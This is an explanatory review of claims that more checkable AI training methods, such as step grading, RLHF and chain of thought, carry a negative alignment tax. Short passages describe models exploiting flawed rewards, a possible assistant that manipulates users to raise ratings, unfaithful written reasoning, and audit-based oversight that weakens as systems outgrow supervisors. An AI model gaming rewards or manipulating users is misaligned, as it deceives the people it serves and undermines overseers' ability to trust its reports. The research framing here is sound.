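# Do more checkable AI training methods also perform better? The claims of a negative alignment tax

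## What a negative alignment tax is and who has claimed one

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to ensure that an AI system behaves as people want it to. There is a negative alignment tax when the safer method also performs better, so that even a developer with no interest in safety would have a reason to adopt it.

The usual examples of a negative alignment tax are grading each step of a mathematical solution, training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and having a model reason in words before it answers. Each seems to make a system's work easier to check. Checkability here means how reliably a person or a weaker AI model can tell from a system's output whether its work is right.

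### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that a careful AGI project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, human-like competence.) He gave ordinary engineering reasons: safety properties require more code and longer testing, and a careful team has to give up shortcuts it can't inspect.

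Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is simply competent. He posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In his map of the field, he separates alignment from competence and applies the tax only to alignment. The tax can then be handled by persuading companies and governments to accept it, or by doing research that shrinks it. A negative tax would blur the separation, since work on alignment would also improve competence.

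Researchers at the AI company Anthropic then measured the tax on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or write code. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked whether aligned models are weaker than "raw or unaligned" ones, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". To align the models, they only put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task, and they compared the results with and without them. On two tests of writing Python code, the conversations made the smaller models significantly worse and the two largest noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size lost a little accuracy. The same method therefore produced a tax or a bonus depending on the model and the task.

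### Counting the cost

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to people who supply feedback. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment adds before a model is released. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and Leike thought OpenAI could by then do the same work in three by reusing data and code.

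The performance tax affects companies most directly. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He added that the products also differed in other ways. For AI systems that do alignment research, where no market is involved, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

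Leike puts a monetary cost on lost performance by converting it into computing power. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores less. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power while answering to reach Z, the tax is T%. One way to use more computing power is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one that a scoring model ranks highest. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model does twice the work, so its tax is 100%.

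Leike's other example contains a slip. If a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, he counts 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader pointed out that the total work is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90%, or 130% of the original, which makes the tax 30%. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs N answers and the rest need one, the tax is *f* × (N − 1). (Multiplying *f* by N, as Leike did here, would turn his own best-of-2 example into a 200% tax.)

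The same calculation can give a negative tax. If the unaligned model needs four answers to match one from the aligned model, the aligned model uses a quarter of the computing, which is a tax of −75%. But extra answers help only when something can pick out the good ones, and some losses may remain however many answers are sampled. The calculation also leaves out whatever the developer spent before the model was used.

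### The methods

A language model that has only had its initial training on text is called a *pretrained* or raw model. It continues whatever text it receives and isn't especially inclined to help. Developers then train it further in a stage called fine-tuning.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. For example, suppose a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. To find the numerator, a model might write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14, which is correct.

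There are two ways to give feedback on such a solution. *Outcome supervision* depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a computer can compare the 14 with an answer key. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each line. Suppose a model mistakenly writes 5x = 6x + 14, which gives x = −14, and then drops the minus sign to get 14. Outcome supervision rewards that solution in full, while process supervision marks the faulty line.

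Developers often use the feedback to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. An outcome reward model learns from final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels on the steps. A developer can use either one to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions, which is called best-of-N, or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

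*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT. First, people write examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare several of the model's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax in the form of lower scores on some standard language tests, but greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text training back in.

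### The claims

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) made an early claim for RLHF. It reported "alignment bonuses" for larger models, which did better than their raw counterparts on tests that gave no worked examples and equally well on tests that gave a few. Small models got worse, which the paper described as a severe tax. Asked whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities, Bai, Jones and colleagues answered with "an almost-categorical no". Leike went further on everyday usefulness. He judged the tax there to be quite significantly negative, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a raw model of similar size.

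OpenAI made the claim for grading steps a year later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that a process reward model picked out correct solutions to hard mathematics problems more often than an outcome reward model did, and wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". They hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt process supervision, but said that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), also limits the claim to "at least in the math domain".

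That claim covers both performance and safety, but Lightman and colleagues measured only performance. For safety, they argued that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded for good outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. The argument is reasonable, but they did not train the solution-writing model against either reward model, so the experiment could not show whether grading each step makes a model's own reasoning safer.

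*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a general strategy based on such results. It argues for building systems that are more capable because of their alignment properties, which would be better than the zero tax that people who write about the subject usually treat as the best case. The post reasons that companies will keep building more powerful AI in any case, so the safety techniques most likely to spread are those that a company couldn't leave out without falling behind its competitors.

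RLHF is the post's leading example. The major developers adopted it because it made their models better at tasks and conversation, and it also made the outputs less toxic. The post notes that GPT-4 is more useful and more aligned than the raw model underneath it. For process supervision, the post relies mainly on o1, a series of OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, and cites a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). This second example is weak because, as a commenter observed, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation for o1 that process supervision had played any part in its training.

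The post calls the idea speculative and concedes that RLHF probably won't scale. It also acknowledges that even a technique with a negative tax may involve some choices between slightly more performance and slightly more safety. Several commenters went further and doubted that the term "negative alignment tax" makes sense for a whole technique.

### What "checkable" can mean

These claims run together different properties.

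In process supervision, a supervisor grades the steps of the work. This requires steps that are right or wrong more or less on their own, and a supervisor competent to grade them. Mathematics suits this very well. It is much less obvious what the steps of a business plan or a poem would be, or who could grade them.

A chain of thought instead offers text that a reader can follow. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. Text can be legible even if no one grades it. It can also be legible but misleading, because the reasoning a model writes down may differ from how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness* is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A reader can check the argument in an unfaithful chain of thought and still learn little about the model.

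RLHF aligns a model only in the loosest sense, which is that people approve of its behaviour. A rater picks one of two outputs, perhaps after verifying both or perhaps just for its tone, and the reward model learns from the choice either way. Nothing in the procedure requires the chosen output to be easier to verify. Ouyang and colleagues said that their method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. Approval will tend to become a less reliable sign of correctness as tasks get harder, and Leike expected present techniques to stop working once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. RLHF is therefore an awkward example for anyone arguing that more checkable methods perform better, because its gains show only that training on approval can improve a model.

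### Compared with what?

"Performs better" needs a *baseline*, the alternative against which one measures the gain or loss, and at least three are in use.

The easiest baseline to beat is the raw pretrained model. Askell and colleagues compared their prompted models with it, Bai and colleagues did the same for RLHF, and Leike's definition of the performance tax also refers to it. It is a natural choice for detecting damage, since the comparison can reveal abilities that the raw model had and the aligned one lacks. But it is a generous test of a negative tax, because raw models follow instructions so poorly that many kinds of further training would improve them, whether or not the training was aimed at safety.

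A harder test uses as its baseline the standard method that developers would otherwise have used. Lightman and colleagues compared process supervision with outcome supervision and with majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one without any reward model. Beating these methods is stronger evidence than beating a raw model, but a reader would still need to know how much effort went into the older method and whether both methods had equally good data.

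To match the definition of the tax, a checkable method should be compared with the best method that ignores checkability, on an equal budget. A rival developer who cared only about sales would not sell a raw model, but would probably run RLHF too and tell the raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. In mathematics, the rival would spend the money for step grading on whatever raised scores fastest. That sum is not small. A computer can mark the final answers to the problems that Lightman and colleagues used, but people had to supply the roughly 800,000 step labels in their training data. Step grading can therefore have a negative performance tax and a positive development tax at once. Researchers can only approximate the comparison with the best rival method, because nobody can be certain of having found it, and the best one in 2023 may not be the best one now.

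Interpreting any reported gain therefore requires knowing the baseline, the domain, and how much labeling, training and answer-time computation each side was allowed. It also requires knowing whether checkability caused the gain, which is the hardest to establish because each of these methods changes something else as well. Step labels carry more information than a single verdict on the answer. Writing out reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers, and preference data teaches it to follow instructions. Lightman and colleagues attribute their result to the labels' showing exactly where a solution went wrong. People could provide such labels only because the steps were checkable, so checkability could plausibly have led to the better performance in that case. A similar connection is much harder to find for RLHF.

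## Theory: when a restriction on training can raise performance

It seems that no negative alignment tax can last, because requiring a system to be checkable rules out some of the systems a developer could possibly build and adds none. The best remaining system can therefore perform at most as well as the best system overall. The tax is zero if the best system overall is checkable, and positive otherwise.

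A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* applied similar reasoning to goals. An agent that pursues goal A will do less well at A if it must also serve goal B, so in the limit, serving goals other than its own always reduces an agent's performance on its own goals. The post's reply was that developers should make other people's welfare part of the agent's own goals. That may be good for safety, but it doesn't answer the objection, because performance measured on A alone will still be lower.

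### What a limited budget changes

The argument is valid, but it compares the best systems that could exist, and finding those would take an unlimited search. Real developers have limited data, computing power and time, so they get whatever their training method finds within those limits. A restriction can help them by ruling out unproductive options that the search would otherwise have explored. For example, many image-recognition networks apply the same pattern detector at every position in the picture. Because these networks can't learn a separate rule for each part of the picture, they need fewer examples.

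Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| | Small budget | 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted method | 80 | 90 |
| Unrestricted method | 70 | 94 |
| Tax on the restricted method | −10 points | +4 points |

At the small budget, the restricted method has a negative tax of ten points. At the large budget, the unrestricted method has had time to find something better, and the tax is positive. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, they meet at about 87 points, when the budget is roughly 27 times the small one. Someone who ran only the small experiment would correctly report a negative tax, but that result wouldn't hold for a company that could afford the large budget.

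The argument about maxima shows only where the two curves end up. They might cross next year, or only at a budget no one will ever have, in which case the negative tax is permanent in practice. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by repeating the comparison at larger budgets.

The argument also depends on the developer maximizing the right thing. Outcome supervision also rewards mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer, such as the dropped minus sign described earlier. If the training score has flaws like this, an unlimited search will find the system that best exploits them, which may not be the one that solves the most problems. A restriction that blocks the exploit could then improve real performance at any budget. Step grading also gives the learner labels it would not otherwise have, so it isn't purely a restriction.

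### How much information a step label carries

The usual explanation for why step labels help is that they make *credit assignment* easier, which means working out which of many steps caused a success or a failure. Lightman and colleagues gave this explanation for their result.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. All ten steps are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so 65% of solutions fail. In information theory, learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, so less likely events provide more. The label "wrong" therefore provides −log₂ 0.65, or about 0.6 bits, but it doesn't show which step went wrong first. It could be any of the ten, though earlier steps are more likely (15% for the first step, 6% for the last). Identifying that step adds about 3.3 bits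 on average, five times as much as the label.

On harder problems, checking only the final answer provides even less information. If each step is only 70% reliable, 97% of solutions fail, so a "wrong" label provides only about 0.04 bits. The location of the first error still adds about 2.7 bits. A "right" label provides 5.1 bits, but only about one attempt in 35 receives one.

Averaged over right and wrong solutions, an answer label carries 0.93 bits of information at 90% reliability and 0.19 bits at 70%. A step label, which also gives the location of any first error, carries about 3.1 and 2.9 bits. The step label is therefore about three times as informative as the answer label on the easier problems and about fifteen times as informative on the harder ones. If a step label costs ten times as much as an answer label, then by this rough calculation the developer should buy answer labels for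 the easier problems and step labels for the harder ones.

Counting bits is crude because it measures how far a label narrows the possibilities, not how much a model learns from the label. The model also sees the text of each solution. If most solutions that contain a certain move fail, the answer labels will gradually add up to evidence against that move, even though no single label identifies it as the error.

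### Recovering step grades from final answers

With enough data, a learner can infer a surprising amount about individual steps from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. Many people had expected an exponential gap.

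The learner has recorded solutions, each with a total reward but no rewards for individual steps. It assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, and it estimates them by finding the values whose sums best match the totals. This resembles solving simultaneous equations. If steps A and B together earn 1, and A and C together earn 0, then B is worth one more than C. The learner can use these estimates as though someone had graded the steps.

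Suppose one wants to predict how much reward a new *policy*, meaning a way of choosing steps, will earn on average. To get within ε of the truth, the number of recorded solutions that suffices is, up to a constant,

*H*³ × *C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / ε²

Here *H* is the number of steps, |*R*| is the number of candidate reward models (one of which must be correct), and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. *C* measures *coverage* as the largest ratio, over all situations and choices, of how often the new policy makes a choice to how often the recorded data contain it. If the new policy relies on choices that the data rarely contain, *C* is very large.

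Jia and colleagues showed that *C* only has to cover how much more likely the new policy is than the old one at single steps. Earlier analyses of outcome learning typically depended on the ratio for the whole sequence, which can be far larger. Suppose that at each of ten steps the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice. It is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the whole sequence, but the single-step ratio can be as low as 2, provided that different routes lead back to the same situations.

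That proviso is a problem for language models because the usual analysis treats all the text so far as the situation. Two solutions that reach the same equation in different words therefore still count as being in different situations. The last situation then contains the entire solution, and the single-step ratio goes back up to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method for training language models on preferences. Standard guarantees for step supervision depend on the same ratio, so they weaken too. The theorem still gives the two kinds of supervision similar guarantees, but these no longer ensure that either will learn efficiently. A real model may treat two phrasings as equivalent, but *C* does not account for this.

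Powers of *H* can also be large. For ten steps, *H*³ is 1,000. This is an upper limit on the data, not an estimate of how much more a developer would need, but a theorem that ignores such factors can't show which method a company should use. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded solutions and counts only examples, not computation. Jia and colleagues concluded that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, but even if they are right, a developer has to use the algorithms that exist.

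The theorem also assumes that both kinds of supervision describe the same reward, with the step rewards adding up to the total. But human graders in mathematics can mark a faulty line even when the final answer is right. A learner that sees only final answers can't detect a fault that never changes them, however many answers it sees.

Jia and colleagues also studied a way to produce step rewards without human graders. A developer has the model complete a half-finished solution many times and counts how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 60% before a step and 30% after it, the step has an *advantage* of −30 points. They proved that a policy that maximizes the advantage also maximizes the original reward. They also constructed a case in which using the raw success rate (30% in this example) as the reward instead loses at least a third of the maximum total reward. Nobody has to read the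 steps for this method to work, so a benefit from step-level feedback is not necessarily a benefit from checkability.

### When answers are not enough

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the near-equivalence to learners that collect their own data as they go, again assuming good coverage, but also constructed two-step problems where it fails. In these problems, the learner knows in advance how each choice leads to the next situation, but it doesn't know the reward rule, which has *d* adjustable numbers. With a reward after each step, the required number of attempts grows roughly as *d*². With only the total, it grows exponentially in *d*. The difficulty comes from the form of the reward, which the total conceals, and not from the length of the problems.

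In another model, the problem is the length of the reasoning chain. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats the chain like a production line and considers only whether the work at each stage is sound. Sound and unsound work can lead to similar results at the next stage, so each stage weakens the evidence of earlier mistakes. If a fraction η of the signal survives each stage, a mistake *k* stages from the end leaves only ηᵏ of its signal in the final result. Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, final tests can assess only about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs a checkpoint. If η is 0.90, they can assess up to 72 stages, which covers the whole process. More data extends this range slowly; at η = 0.85, ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages.

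This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because the coverage ratio in Emadi's model grows exponentially with length, which violates their assumption. Which of the two better describes a language model is an empirical question. Emadi also warns that a reward that adds up step grades can look nearly perfect while most solutions are wrong. A model that gets 99% of steps right scores 99 out of 100 on average, but only 37% of its 100-step solutions are free of errors.

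How closely the result depends on the steps also matters. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If the verdicts are accurate and the true outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, the written reasoning must contain information about the steps, even though the training rewarded only the verdict. This no longer follows when the outcome depends less on the steps. The dependence is close in a mathematical proof but weaker in a business plan, since a sound plan may fail through bad luck. When the dependence is weaker, the results reveal less about the steps, but getting the steps right also does less to secure the result.

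In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) estimates how much step labels help in training a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. For solutions with *n* steps, Guo claims that learning from answers alone takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as learning from step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The gap appears only if two models can give the same answers equally often while reasoning differently. This condition makes sense, because otherwise the answers would already contain any information the steps could provide.

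The ratio of 6.7 is doubtful because the theorem's own bounds don't support it. The theorem states that with *T* examples of *n* steps each, the error is at most *d* × *n* × ln(*T*/*n*)/*T* with step labels and at least *d* × *n* × ln(*T*)/*T* with answer labels, where *d* measures the complexity of the task. These expressions differ only inside the logarithm. For 20 steps, *d* = 10 and a target error of 0.1, they give about 13,000 and 20,000 examples, a ratio of 1.5.

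Guo also measured a ratio of 4.8 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistaken labels. This is decent evidence that step labels saved data in that experiment, but a single ratio, at an average length of 14.3 steps, can't show that the advantage grows as *n*/ln *n*.

### What writing out the steps adds

Chain of thought has a separate theoretical justification, based on how much sequential computation a model can do before it answers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model that answers immediately is limited to the sequential computation in those layers. Writing intermediate steps first lets it run through the layers again, using its earlier results as input.

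Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it ends up after a list of a hundred swaps. A model that answers immediately must combine all the swaps within its layers, while one that writes down the ball's position after each swap has to follow only one swap at a time.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result, a transformer's power increases with the number of intermediate steps. If that number can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to the same paper, Li and colleagues showed that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise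 need proportionally more layers. Feng and colleagues proved a related result for arithmetic and systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly must grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer, but one of constant size can solve them by writing out the derivation.

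None of these results depends on people being able to read the tokens. The tokens work as memory, and the model in the cup example could record the third cup as "C", "3" or "zebra" as long as it used the code consistently. Researchers have gone further and replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If extra computation explains the benefit of chain of thought, the readability is a by-product of training on human text, and a developer could in principle keep the benefit without it. The theorems also show only what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, not that training will find those settings.

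Demonstrated steps can make that search easier. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares a learner that sees only the last symbol of a chain with one that sees the whole chain. Both have to predict the last symbol on new problems. For the learner that sees the whole chain, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the chain's length, provided the set of possible rules isn't too rich. For the learner that sees only the last symbol, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or follow almost any pattern in between, depending on the set of rules. In the worst case, this learner needs on the order of 100 times as many examples for a chain of 1,000 symbols as for a chain of ten.

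This is a clear example of extra supervision improving learning, but it differs considerably from process supervision. The learner studies correct chains produced by the rule it is trying to learn, whereas in process supervision a grader marks the steps in the model's own attempts. The chains in the main analysis are also strings of zeros and ones, so readability again does not contribute to the improvement.

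Some experiments suggest that models need guidance to make good use of extra room for computation. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied models that reason through internal numerical states instead of words. When trained only on final answers, a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did not do much better on grade-school mathematics problems than a model that answered directly. It did much better when it learned from written steps, and the even smaller GPT-2 showed the same pattern. These models are very small by current standards, but the result fits the idea that written steps help partly because people can supply examples of them. If so, readability contributes to performance at least indirectly.

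### Is zero the floor?

Even if a checkable method beats the old one, it's debatable whether its tax is negative. One commenter on the 2024 post made a good argument for keeping zero as the minimum, using the example of RLHF that rewards only helpfulness. The commenter very much doubted that ignoring harm would make the model less capable, and thought it would probably help. On this view, training on preferences brings the gain, and the safety part still carries some tax. Similarly, the commenter argued that agents are more capable when they think through the consequences of an action before taking it, but that considering the ethical consequences as well as the practical ones takes slightly longer.

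Another commenter would ignore the methods with a negative tax. If 90% of alignment methods raised capabilities cost-effectively and 10% did not, this commenter would still say the 10% carry an alignment tax. The commenter also counted alignment spending as a positive tax, even if it improves the model, when the lab could gain more capability by spending the money elsewhere.

The post concedes that it may be too simple to label a whole technique, since a small change in how developers apply it could produce misaligned behaviour. But it places RLHF among the methods that by their nature improve both safety and capability, as distinct from those a developer can direct at either one. It also responds to the point about opportunities by suggesting that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities. One objection was that alignment work could make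 AI more useful on average while a safe transformative system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The reply agreed, but expressed the hope that such techniques would draw developers towards safer designs.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether performance is compared before or after the new method is adopted. In the invented example, the old method scores 70 and the checkable one 80. Before anyone adopts the new method, a developer has a selfish reason to switch, and "negative tax" is a fair name for the ten-point gain. Once everyone has switched, 80 is the baseline. If a careful developer then adds a safety measure that lowers the score to 77, the tax is three points, and the earlier gain doesn't reduce it. Proponents are right about which methods get adopted, but as critics point out, adoption doesn't remove the performance losses that other safety measures cause. The critics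 have the better case on RLHF, because any competitor can use a version that rewards only helpfulness.

### When the system outgrows its supervisor

Whether the tax is positive or negative may also depend on how capable the system is compared with the people checking it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes allows that the tax on a form of process supervision might be zero or negative for present systems, but he expects it to become "super high" as AI approaches the point of transforming society. In the proposal he examines, from Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, an AI thinks in a sealed environment and proposes an action. People audit a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and the training rewards the AI only for how good the proposal looks to the auditor, not for what happens afterwards.

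Byrnes mainly worries that the auditor will lack the context to judge the AI's proposals. An AI that has been designing an aircraft for months might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but to reward it properly, the auditor must distinguish it from thousands of similar questions that would achieve nothing, and that could mean redoing much of the project. An AI that aims only to do well in the audit has no other reason to prefer the useful question.

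Requests for information are especially hard to judge. Suppose the AI proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure, and can reward only requests that seem likely to resolve an uncertainty. Byrnes also expects the method to rule out good actions whose reasons people can't follow, citing move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. More thorough audits would reduce all these losses but cost more, so part of the tax would become a financial cost instead of a loss in performance.

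He assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find.

Mathematics offers a partial answer. The auditor in Karnofsky's scheme must know where the project is going to judge whether a step is a good idea, whereas a grader of proofs can usually judge whether a step is valid while knowing much less. The grader can therefore approve a valid step that looks strange, and a formal verifier can check inferences that would exhaust a person. Where such a test exists, the system can become far better than its supervisor at finding solutions without losing the benefit of step grading. Nobody has a comparable test for aircraft design or most other work, so the tax that Byrnes describes could well appear there.

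## Controlled comparisons of step grading and answer grading in mathematics

Most of the problems in these studies have a single right answer, and a competent reader can usually find the line where a solution goes wrong. Researchers can therefore supervise either the steps or the answers on the same problems and compare the results. The two best-known comparisons seem to disagree. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two methods led to about the same number of right answers. A year later, OpenAI researchers found that supervising steps led to more.

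### Grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems that a model gets wrong, and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution still contains a wrong step. A computer can measure final-answer error by comparing numbers, but people had to read the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each model to measure trace error.

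The main comparison was between two ways of training the model that writes the solutions. In the answer-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. The researchers repeated this for up to five rounds. In the step-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, so every step was supervised, but by demonstration rather than grading.

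The two versions got similar numbers of answers right. With majority voting over 96 samples, the final-answer error was 23.5% for the model trained on answers and 22.3% for the model trained on human solutions. When an outcome reward model weighted the votes, the errors fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models' reasoning differed much more. With majority voting, the trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on answers and 11.4% for the other model. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

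Uesato and colleagues also used reward models to provide feedback for reinforcement learning. In one version, the model learned to imitate whichever of 96 complete solutions an outcome reward model scored highest. In another, a process reward model picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn, and the model learned from the resulting solution. The table gives the results when a reward model also helped choose the final answer.

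| Starting point | Further training | Reward model choosing the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Right answers | Outcome | 14.2% | 3.7% |
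| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues compared the 12.4% trace error in the first row with the 3.8% in the last row, which came from what they called their best process-based method. But only the second of these models started from human solutions, so the two differ in more than feedback. A model that started from human solutions and then trained on right answers alone had a trace error of 3.7%. The human solutions therefore seem to account for much of the gap, and step grades for little of it.

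The trace error rates are also imprecise. The 12.4% is the average of 2.1%, which counts only errors that both raters saw, and 22.8%, which counts errors that at least one rater saw. The 3.8% is likewise the average of 0.5% and 7.1%. The model trained only on answers probably did reason worse, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest test of step grades, because the same model writes the solutions and only the reward model changes. Step grades reduced the final-answer error by only 0.7 points and the trace error by only 0.9. The two reward models were about equally good as feedback for reinforcement learning when 96 samples were available. When the model gave only its most likely solution, training with the outcome reward model led to fewer wrong answers (31.2% against 34.4%).

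Step supervision had a performance tax of roughly zero on these problems. It still took more work to develop, because a full solution requires hundreds of tokens of human-written text per question, while a final answer requires one to four.

### How a model trained on answers learned to check steps

Using an outcome reward model for feedback instead of the right answers cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although no one had graded steps for training. To find out why, Uesato and colleagues examined the reward model's predictions after each line of a solution. The predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the model's own training labels only 77%.

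The reward model's ratings will inevitably differ from some of its training labels. Suppose the only mistake in a ten-line solution is in line 8. Line 3 is labeled "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong, but the reward model can't predict the later mistake and will probably rate line 3 highly, as a person would. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the pattern was similar when the researchers considered only the last line. They suspect that it was easier for the reward model to recognize sound steps than to solve the problem itself and compare answers. In mathematics a bad step usually ruins the answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right.

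If that is correct, checkability helped answer grading too. The outcome reward model could learn to check the work because the solutions were written in steps that are mostly right or wrong on their own. This makes it harder to show that step labels are better, because answer grading recovers much of the same information.

Uesato and colleagues warned that results may differ in domains other than mathematics. An assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation. Grading each action separately would remove the reward for this later effect on ratings, provided the grader recognized bad actions. Experiments on GSM8K cannot test this.

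Sound reasoning seemed to have one practical benefit. When the researchers let a model decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, the error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Error fell fivefold for models that had learned from human solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on answers. A reward model's confidence may be more reliable when right answers come with right steps, though the researchers thought this needed more study. On pre-algebra problems from another collection, every model failed on 60 to 70% of questions, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference.

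### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a stronger model and far more step labels. They started from GPT-4 before any RLHF and trained it further on mathematical text. They trained one version, the generator, to put each step on its own line and used it to write all the solutions.

Human labelers then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and to contain only calculations that a reader could easily verify. A positive step also had to make progress, and every other step was negative. A correct step could therefore be marked negative because it was too hard to check. This requirement is the experiment's most direct link between checkability and training, although nobody measured its effect.

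The labelers could see the correct answer but not a worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. Before the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. For nearly all the data, they stopped labeling a solution at the first step they marked as negative.

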